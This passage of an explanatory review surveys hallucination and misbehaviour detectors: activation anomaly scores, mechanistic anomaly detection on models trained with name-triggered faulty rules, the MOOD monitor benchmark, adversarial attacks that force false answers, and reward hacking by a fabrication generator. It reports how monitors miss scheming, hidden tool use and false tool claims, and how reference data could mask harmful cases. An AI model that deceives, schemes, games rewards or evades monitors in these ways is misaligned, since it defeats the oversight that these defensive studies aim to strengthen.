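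Tomov and colleagues show that a better formula would not solve the problem of questions with multiple answers. In their example, a model is asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. Suppose the model gives these probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the correct distribution of answers is also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model's error is zero. If only DPP-4 inhibitors were right, its error would be −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no score computed from that output alone can distinguish them.

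Tomov and co-authors found that existing methods did little better than chance on two new datasets with several right answers per question. Goloburda and co-authors reported less negative results, probably because the two groups count errors differently. Tomov and co-authors estimated the correct distribution of answers from how often facts occur together in text. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, that distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it has a large error on their measure because it leaves out Anna. Goloburda and co-authors accepted any valid answer, which is closer to what catching errors requires. Under that rule, the methods became weaker but still beat random rejection.

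Some researchers reply that ambiguity should be measured separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a signal for how ambiguous the question is. The signal comes from outside the sampled answers, so it avoids the impossibility result. But the models that supply it need training questions labelled as ambiguous or not, and the experiments covered only questions and answers in English.

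## Unusual activations as anomalies

A model may write the same sentence whether it recalls a fact or guesses correctly. The activations behind the sentence may still differ, because each layer of a large network computes thousands of numbers for every token and only part of that information reaches the text. A detector that monitors activations could therefore catch errors that look ordinary in the output, perhaps including some that the model repeats every time.

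Anomaly detectors for activations in principle need only examples of normal behaviour, whereas probes usually learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Li and colleagues left activations out of their multiple-testing procedure because outsiders cannot read them in closed models, and reading them can take substantial resources even in open ones.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a network has only two activations, and both average zero over a large number of normal answers. The horizontal one has a variance of 4, the vertical one has a variance of 0.25, and they are uncorrelated. New answers at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. But the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four. The Mahalanobis distance measures departures in this way:

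d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the normal cases and Σ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. In the example,

d(2, 0) = √(2²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 1

d(0, 2) = √(0²/4 + 2²/0.25) = 4

The formula comes from assuming that normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The logarithm of the probability density at x is then a constant minus d(x)²/2, so ranking answers by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable their activations are.

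Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between activations. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and only 0.1 along the diagonal through (1, −1), so their Mahalanobis distances are √(2/1.9), or about 1.03, and √(2/0.1), or about 4.47. A detector that checked each activation separately would miss (1, −1), because neither coordinate is unusual on its own.

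A real layer has thousands of activations, but the same calculation works after rotating the axes so that the directions are uncorrelated. If λ_i is the variance in direction i and y_i is the new answer's departure from the mean in that direction, then

d² = Σ y_i²/λ_i

For normal cases, each direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance. A normal answer in a layer with 3,600 activations therefore has a distance of about 60, so developers have to set the threshold from the distances of normal cases they kept aside.

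Dividing by the variance gives a lot of influence to directions in which normal cases barely vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined this effect in a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, using pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The network's final layer had 512 directions. Using only the nine with the most variance classified photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512, while using the other 503 gave only 20.5%. However, the 503 were better at detecting anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the full distance, compared with 0.88 for the nine.

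In that network, then, the Mahalanobis distance relied mostly on information that hardly affected the classification. That information is useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but relying on it makes the distance a weaker sign of error, since an activation can be far from the mean in a direction unrelated to whether the answer is right. This evidence comes from images, and language models may behave differently. But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also recommends treating Mahalanobis scores for language models as signs of how familiar a case is rather than how confident the model is in its answer.

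### EigenScore

Comparing a model's activations across several answers to one question is another way to define normal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed a score of this kind, EigenScore, which is the counterpart of semantic entropy for activations. The model writes ten answers, and the method takes the activations of each answer's last token from a middle layer. It then builds a matrix Σ of the similarities between the ten sets of activations. For K answers,

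EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σ ln λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, and α is a small constant (0.001) that keeps the logarithms finite.

For example, suppose two answers each have activations of length 1. If the activations are identical, the eigenvalues of Σ are 2 and 0, and the score is about −3.11. If their similarity is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the score is −0.83. If the activations are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1, and the score is about 0. A higher score means more varied answers. Because similarity is a matter of degree, the method doesn't require a judgment on whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" mean the same thing, the step where semantic entropy failed in the BSkyB example.

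For LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, 0.82 on SQuAD, 0.77 on Natural Questions and 0.83 on TriviaQA. A simple measure of overlap in wording scored 0.75, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.83 on the same datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, plain perplexity did slightly better than either.

Chen and co-authors also tried the energy score, a standard out-of-distribution detector that uses the network's output scores instead of its activations. On CoQA and SQuAD, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.52 across three models. In most of these tests, wrong answers looked slightly more normal than right ones, so a detector that recognises unfamiliar images may not recognise false answers.

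Like other methods that compare a model's answers, EigenScore can miss an error the model repeats, because ten identical wrong answers get a low score. Chen and co-authors try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme activations, which they suspect make models overconfident. As the model writes, the method limits each activation in the next-to-last layer to a range that excludes roughly the highest and lowest 0.2% of recent values. This raised AUROC by at most 1.8 percentage points. They measured the improvement on all errors together, so it is unclear how many repeated errors clipping helps detect.

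A later test by a rival group suggests that the weakness remains. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) ran EigenScore on LLaMA-2-7B-chat and found AUROCs of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on CoQA, but only 0.52, near chance, on TruthfulQA. This is not surprising, since TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions, which a model may well repeat in every sample. Chen and colleagues had reported 77 to 81% accuracy on the same questions, but they used the threshold that worked best and sample prompts from the dataset, so the two results are hard to compare.

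### HaloScope

HaloScope takes as its reference a large collection of the model's own answers to different questions, right and wrong ones mixed together without labels. Du and colleagues assume that most of these answers are true and that the false ones lie farther from the centre. The method subtracts the mean from the activations and finds the k directions v_j in which they vary most. Each answer, with centred activations f, then gets the score

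ζ = (1/k) Σ σ_j ⟨f, v_j⟩²

where ⟨f, v_j⟩ is the answer's departure in direction v_j, and σ_j is larger for directions with more variation. HaloScope provisionally labels answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true, and trains a small classifier on these labels. Only the classifier judges new answers.

HaloScope's formula does nearly the opposite of the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example with k = 1, it gives (2, 0) a high score and (0, 2) a score of zero, while the Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The difference makes sense given what each reference collection contains. If a collection includes many false answers that all lie to one side, they create much of the variation in that direction. In a collection of only correct answers, the same direction may have little variation, so a false answer would stand out.

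On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels. The test used only about 200 questions, so the gap may be due to chance. HaloScope's AUROC was 0.77 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on CoQA and 0.94 on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

HaloScope still needs some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled questions per dataset to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The assumption that most answers are true is also doubtful for hard questions. The compact models in *HalluScan* got nearly all of TruthfulQA wrong, so false answers would be the normal ones there. HaloScope's good result on TruthfulQA suggests that the method can still work on hard questions, although using labelled questions to choose the settings may have helped.

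A newer method, *D-Score* (2026), measures how a model's activations spread across directions from token to token during one forward pass over a text. It needs neither extra samples nor a trained classifier. The hypothesis is that when a text makes a claim that conflicts with what the model represents internally, the activations may have to encode both the claim and some uncertainty about it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

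Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a network produced an answer in the usual way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in 2022. It is attractive when people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. A developer could record the activations behind easy answers known to be right, then flag a hard answer if the network seems to have reached it by a different process.

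To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, when the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob's rule is to answer yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which is wrong for Sydney but right for Tokyo. For addition, the rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 24 + 31 = 65. The researchers trained eight base models on each of 12 such datasets, giving 96 models.

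The detector used probes that estimated, from each layer's activations, whether the statement in the question was true. It combined the estimates from all the layers, fitted a Gaussian to those for Alice's easiest questions, and computed each new case's Mahalanobis distance. It had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so recognising difficulty alone would not help.

Averaged over the datasets, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, 0.95 corresponds to 85% recall at a 10% false positive rate. The detector was weaker on questions about capital cities (0.69 to 0.90), school science (0.72 to 0.83) and authors (0.72 to 0.88). The models had not learned to behave very differently for Alice and Bob on these datasets, so there was less to detect. Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector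 without any examples of Bob's behaviour, but five of their seven types of probe were trained on correct labels for Alice's questions.

A bigger problem was that every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. They trained the detector on easy questions with four of the first 16 names and tested it on hard questions with names it had never encountered. With Mistral 7B, detection was at least as hard as before on every dataset except one, and often much harder.

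With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. At a 10% false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a recall of about 36%. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test cases did better, reaching 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. AUROC varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean over all the detectors tried.

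| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| School science | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures came from problems with the experiment. Llama never properly learned the faulty rules for hemispheres, implication and school science, so the detectors had little to detect. In the school science data, almost all the easy statements were true and almost all the hard ones were false, so every test case was unusual in a way that had nothing to do with the faulty rule. The results for city populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn those faulty rules and the detectors were still close to chance.

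Trying different detectors had limited benefit. One alternative to the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor, checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a large dictionary of features, and counts how many of a case's active features were never active in normal cases. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of these two methods correlated with those of the Mahalanobis distance at 0.97 and 0.99. Methods that estimated how changes inside the network would affect its answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but they were less accurate overall, and simply combining them with the activation detectors did not improve the result.

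The detectors also responded more to how an answer was produced than to whether it was correct. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer and 0.79 where it gave a wrong one. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work this way, and it could catch cases like reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. But for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, flags on right ones are false alarms.

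Johnston and colleagues wonder whether detection is harder in more capable models, since it worked less well for Llama than for Mistral. But they also cite earlier research in which larger models made anomalies easier to detect, and two models are too few to settle the question.

### MOOD and unfamiliar kinds of failure

The largest recent test of the idea covers misbehaviour in general, not just factual errors. In May 2026, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues) introduced a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It tests guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation with an AI assistant and judge whether it is unsafe. Companies train their guard models on so many known failures that outsiders can hardly find a new kind to test them with. The researchers therefore trained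 their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, excluding the kinds of failure they planned to test.

MOOD has seven test sets of unseen failures:

- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the assistant to comply with something it should refuse;
- false claims about tools, such as saying that a function call succeeded when it returned an error;
- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to a third party;
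- insecure code;
- scheming, in which the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans to behave badly later;
- extreme sycophancy, such as congratulating a user who claims to have murdered 13 people;
- attempts to control what the user does.

They combined the guard model with four types of detector. The first used five guard models and took their highest score, in the hope that their scores would differ on unfamiliar cases. The second measured perplexity under a model trained on safe conversations. The third measured the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. The fourth used an instruction-following model's stated certainty that the conversation was acceptable. For all but the first, the monitor added a multiple of the detector's score to the guard's score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall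 on familiar unsafe conversations, so they didn't use any unseen failures to set it.

Every monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
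| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

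Feng and colleagues summarise this as an increase in recall from 39% to 45%. Their average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, on which all the monitors do well. On the seven unseen failures alone, recall rises from about 31% to 39%. That gain is slightly larger, but the monitors still miss most of these conversations.

The other detectors were less useful. Perplexity alone raised the eight-set average to 43.1%, and asking a model about its certainty raised it to 41.2%. Using five guard models lowered it to 37.1% because their scores were very similar. The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, recall rose from 44.1% to 50.2% with both added, and to 56.3% with only the Mahalanobis distance added.

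False claims about tools are the failures most like hallucination, because the assistant tells the user something untrue in an ordinary tone. Every monitor in the table caught less than 3% of them, and the best result with five other base models was 5.3%. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Very few of the tokens in that conversation are improbable, so averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Sycophantic answers are easier to detect by perplexity because they contain many improbable words of praise. The Mahalanobis distance improved most on the guard alone when a failure's activations lay far from the line on which familiar safe and unsafe conversations fell.

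The detector's performance depends on which network supplies the activations. Measuring the distance in the original Gemma model instead of the trained guard gave an average recall of at most 40.0%, barely above the 38.8% of the guard alone. The successful detector therefore got much of its benefit from a network already trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, and only its last step was label-free.

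A small guard model with anomaly detectors can match the recall of one about 20 times larger without them. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters had a recall of 36.7% with Mahalanobis distance and perplexity added as detectors, while a guard with 32 billion parameters had 36.0% without them. The same detectors raised the larger guard's recall to 43.5%, and they added around seven percentage points at all three Qwen sizes.

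The trend with size is less clear in the Gemma family. The guard with both detectors had a recall of 34.8% at 2 billion parameters, 45.7% at 9 billion and 40.8% at 27 billion. At the largest size, the detectors added only 0.4 points to the guard's own 40.4%. Feng and co-authors suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. They may be right, but until someone tests this, their expectation that the improvement will continue in larger models rests mainly on the three Qwen models.

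The researchers also checked whether more varied labelled examples would make anomaly detection unnecessary. They trained a guard model on six of the seven failures, tested it on the seventh, and compared it with a set of six guards that had each learned only one of the six failures. They counted a conversation as caught by the set if any of its guards flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, the guard with varied training caught 82% of scheming conversations, compared with 58% for the set, and 41% of hidden tool use, compared with 24%. It caught fewer jailbreaks, 61% compared with 69%, and performed about the same as the set on most other failures. More varied examples therefore help with some unfamiliar failures but are not a dependable substitute for anomaly detection.

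### Harmless anomalies

The 1% false positive rate in MOOD applies only to safe conversations of a familiar kind. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and co-authors machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The reference distribution contained no conversations like these. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance.

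A change of language could easily have such a large effect. If almost all the reference conversations are in English, their activations vary little along the directions that separate English from Swahili, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies any departure along those directions. If the effect were that large and 2% of harmless conversations were in Swahili, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2.9%, and two thirds of the false alarms would come from Swahili conversations.

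The researchers reply that developers can add harmless anomalies to the reference data once someone has checked them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance reduced the false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. In the example above, the overall false positive rate would fall to about 1.1%.

The two-dimensional case shows why so few examples can be enough, and how they might make harmful conversations harder to detect. Suppose 980 normal cases have a vertical variance of 0.25, as before, and Swahili conversations lie at (0, 20), a Mahalanobis distance of 40. Adding 20 Swahili cases raises the vertical variance to about 8.1 and reduces their distance to about 6.9. But the distance of the point (0, 2) also falls, from 4 to about 0.6, so a harmful conversation there would no longer stand out. MOOD could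 not reveal this problem for Swahili, because it has no test set of harmful Swahili conversations.

So the reply is convincing for a single, easily recognised kind of anomaly, such as a new language, but less so for the variety of unusual, harmless requests a chatbot gets, since somebody has to review the alarms for each new kind before adding it. The review is also harder for factual errors, because a reviewer can see at a glance that a conversation is in Swahili but may need to look up whether an unusual answer is true.

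Another possible remedy is to subtract a second Mahalanobis distance, measured from a broad collection of general text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes this relative distance as a way of separating what is new to a task from what is merely rare. If the general text included plenty of Swahili, a Swahili conversation would be close to it but still look new to the task, so the subtraction would not remove the false alarm. In preliminary experiments on the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative distance performed worse than the ordinary one.

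## Adversarial training on deliberately hard errors

Developers build an anomaly detector mostly from normal cases, with few or no examples of the errors it has to catch. Adversarial training supplies such examples by training a system on cases it currently gets wrong. The technique comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify a picture.

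### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim as one formula:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S. E means the average over all inputs.

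The inner step (max) keeps the network fixed and searches for the input change that raises the loss most. The outer step (min) keeps the changed inputs fixed and adjusts the network to reduce its loss on them. Training alternates between the two steps because each adjustment can create new weak points.

For example, suppose a classifier has to distinguish dark pictures, with a brightness of 1, from light ones, with a brightness of 3. It labels everything above 2.8 light, so it gets both right. If an attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.5, the inner step lowers a light picture's brightness to 2.5, and the classifier labels it dark. The outer step then lowers the threshold to, say, 2, and no allowed change can cause an error. If the attacker could change the brightness by more than 1, the two ranges would overlap and no threshold would work for every picture.

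For real pictures, the inner step uses the gradient to find which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel slightly that way, brings the result back within the allowed set and repeats. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for each training example, which multiplies the computation needed. A single large step takes less, but when the allowed changes were large, networks trained that way had no resistance to the repeated attack.

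The formula guarantees that no allowed attack can succeed if the loss is small for every change in S. In practice the search finds only approximate worst cases, and for text it is hard even to define S. A picture of a cat keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, but changing one word can make a true sentence false, so someone has to check the label again. Work on language therefore usually still alternates between attack and training but gives up the guarantee.

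### Three uses of hard errors

The parameters θ in the formula can belong either to the model that writes the answers, which is trained to avoid errors, or to a detector, which is trained to detect them. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language and Foundation Models* covers only prevention and gives no error rates to show how well it works.

Before releasing a model, a developer can also run the inner step alone, searching for failures without training on them. The search produces a list of failures and an estimate of how hard they are to find.

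When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D instead of KRAS G12C. Training the answering model would make the correct answer more likely. By searching for errors before release, the developer would learn that the question causes trouble. If a user then asks about another drug and gets a wrong answer, neither method helps, and only a trained detector could flag the answer.

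### The claim that hallucinations are adversarial examples

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Lies* that hallucinations are a kind of adversarial example. If so, min-max training would be an obvious remedy. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, and altered each correct answer to make it false. A program then replaced tokens in the prompt, one at a time, choosing replacements that made the false answer more probable. In one version, the program could change only a few tokens of the original question. In another, it started from random tokens and produced a prompt that looked like nonsense.

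Changing a few tokens in a question made Vicuna-7B give a chosen false answer for 92% of questions and LLaMA2-7B-chat for 54%. For example, Vicuna-7B answered an altered question about the Second World War by saying that the war began on 1 September 2022, when the United States declared war on the Islamic Caliphate. Prompts that started from random tokens succeeded for 81% of questions with Vicuna-7B and 31% with LLaMA2-7B-chat. The test probably used 26 questions or a small multiple of that, since all four percentages are rounded multiples of 1/26.

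The paper also offers a proof that is weaker than it sounds. The attention block, a basic component of a language model, computes a weighted average of values derived from the input tokens, with weights A_j that sum to 1. Suppose an attacker shifts the embedding of every input token (the list of numbers that represents it) until it equals e_t, the embedding of some target token. The output is then

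Σ A_j W e_t = W e_t

whatever the weights are, where W is a fixed matrix. So an attacker can get any output they like from the block. But this shift amounts to replacing the entire prompt with copies of one token. The proof says nothing about whether small changes are enough, or about how errors arise when nobody is attacking.

The experiments have a similar gap. They show that a program can find prompts that lead to a chosen falsehood, but ordinary hallucinations occur without any such search. The work of Simhi and colleagues, described earlier, provides some better evidence for a connection. In it, a request from a child with a school project turned some correct answers into confident wrong ones. These errors resemble adversarial examples, since the model had the right answer and a harmless change of context was enough to make it answer wrongly.

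Other errors occur because the model never reliably learned a fact, such as an obscure date, so any wording of the question may get a wrong answer. Training the model to give the same answer to every wording could make these errors harder to detect, because it might then repeat one wrong date every time, and methods that compare several answers would miss it. Yao and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for errors that depend on the wording of a prompt, but not for hallucination in general.

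### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a language classifier against human attackers. The researchers wanted a system that continued stories without ever injuring a character. Given three sentences of fan fiction, a language model generated a fourth, and the classifier rejected any continuation it labelled injurious. The researchers chose injuries because people could recognise them without special expertise. The task has little to do with facts, but like an error detector, the classifier flags bad outputs during use.

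They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also got past the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the classifier's score.

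After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They held the total number of snippets constant, so any improvement came from the type of examples rather than their number.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took an average of 20 and 44 minutes.

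Adversarial training changed little on ordinary text. Among 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Recall was this high because the threshold was very cautious: the classifiers rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%. The final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless snippets. By the formula for precision given earlier, only about 9% of its flags were correct.

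Wrongly rejecting a sentence hardly matters for a story generator, because the generator can propose another, and human judges rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. It would be a much bigger problem for a fact checker to reject a quarter of all correct answers. The study is therefore better evidence about how to make a classifier harder to fool than about how to make one accurate enough for routine fact checking.

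In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated blatant failures. A colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass.

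dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. Most of the examples were also borderline cases, since the contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage technically injurious. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new weaknesses, and rewarding them for blatant injuries might have removed the worst failures.

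In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes when he told it to go through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attacker had built the passage to fool a different model. He wrote that the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure in a given model by attacking that model. His point is fair, and it applies to any detector that looks good on hard examples collected by attacking a different detector.

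### OpenAI's critic

Two years later, OpenAI used the same idea to find mistakes in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and comments on specific problems instead of giving a score.

To get hard errors with known locations, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran the current critic and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this rule strictly. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The researchers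 twice updated the critic used for checking, so the inserted bugs became harder as it improved.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were a representative sample of the contractors OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, not the best programmers available. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

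The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless, mostly on subjects other than code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator who could read the critique agreed that the answer had a serious problem 24% of the time. In a separate sample without critiques, second annotators found a serious problem in only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critic was useful for deciding what to check again, but the second annotator saw no serious problem in about three quarters of the answers it flagged.

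CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and deleted the bad ones made fewer false claims than the critic alone and wrote more complete reviews than people without help. But this requires human review, which developers usually build detectors to avoid.

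### Hallucination Self-Play

Human attackers are slow, and they have to keep finding new errors as the detector improves. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (July 2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues replaced the human attackers with a second model. The detector reads a document and an answer, and lists the passages in the answer that the document contradicts or fails to support. If it lists none, the answer counts as faithful. The generator reads a question and some documents, and writes a plausible answer that the documents do not support. Both start from the same base model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and each is frozen while the other trains.

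The detector needs basic skill before it can give useful feedback, so it first trains on RAGTruth, a dataset of language model outputs in which people marked hallucinated passages. A second version of the detector writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. RAGTruth contains no such reasoning, so the researchers sampled many attempts from the base model and kept those that found every passage the annotators had marked.

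#### The generator's reward

In each round, the generator trains first. The frozen detector examines each fabricated answer ten times, with some randomness in its replies. If r is the share of attempts in which it detects the fabrication, then

reward = 1 − r if r > 0, and 0 if r = 0

A fabrication that the detector catches in three of ten tries gets a reward of 0.7, and one that it catches every time gets 0. The highest reward is 0.9, for a fabrication caught exactly once. A fabrication that is never caught also gets 0, because the researchers want examples that are hard but still possible to learn from.

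The inner step of Mądry's min-max objective searches for the most damaging input, whereas this rule gives the generator no reward for a fabrication that the detector always misses. The rule probably keeps training stable, since an answer that always escapes detection may not be false. But it also discourages the generator from producing the errors that the current detector is worst at catching. A later detector might learn to catch them after practising on easier ones, though the reward does not ensure this.

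Once the generator has improved, the researchers freeze it and use its fabrications to train the detector. They keep only those that earn a positive reward against the previous detector and mix them with faithful answers written by the base model. The detector receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

#### Reward hacking

With this reward alone, the generator could score well without fabricating anything, a kind of shortcut researchers call reward hacking. The generator was supposed to write false answers, so the system labeled all its answers as hallucinations. When the detector correctly accepted a faithful answer, the system counted it as a missed hallucination. Such an answer earned a high reward as long as the detector occasionally flagged it by mistake. The resulting data would have taught the detector that faithful answers were hallucinations.

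Yang and co-authors took their questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that comes with correct answers, and used these to check each fabrication. An answer qualifies for a reward if it passes at least one of two tests:

- It does not contain the known correct answer. A text search looks for an exact match, and the base model looks for abbreviations and other names for the same thing.
- It names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. A separate language tool extracts the names.

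An answer that fails both tests earns 0. These tests led the generator to another shortcut, which was to refuse to answer or write something empty. For example, one question asks for the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. The correct answer is 1919, when William Crookes died. A reply that Crookes was a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century passes the first test because it doesn't contain that year, even though it may be true. The researchers want fabrications, such as a reply that Crookes died in 1905. They therefore added a penalty of −1 for refusals and evasive answers, which they identify with a keyword list and a judgment by the base model.

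The researchers tested these safeguards on 500 examples. In the table, "genuinely false" is the share of answers that contained a hallucination in a sample of ten that they read, and "kept" is the number with a positive reward.

| Safeguards | Genuinely false | Average reward | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 0.288 | 91 |
| No penalty for evasive answers | 70% | 0.333 | 277 |
| No test for fabrication | 0% | 1.000 | 500 |
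| Neither | 0% | 1.000 | 500 |

A sample of ten is enough to show that the tests for fabrication matter, since the difference is between nine out of ten and none. The evidence for the penalty is much weaker, because a difference between nine and seven out of ten could easily be due to chance. The average reward of 1.000 is also odd, because the published formula cannot give more than 0.9 with ten tries. Either the experiment used a slightly different rule or the table contains a mistake.

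#### Results

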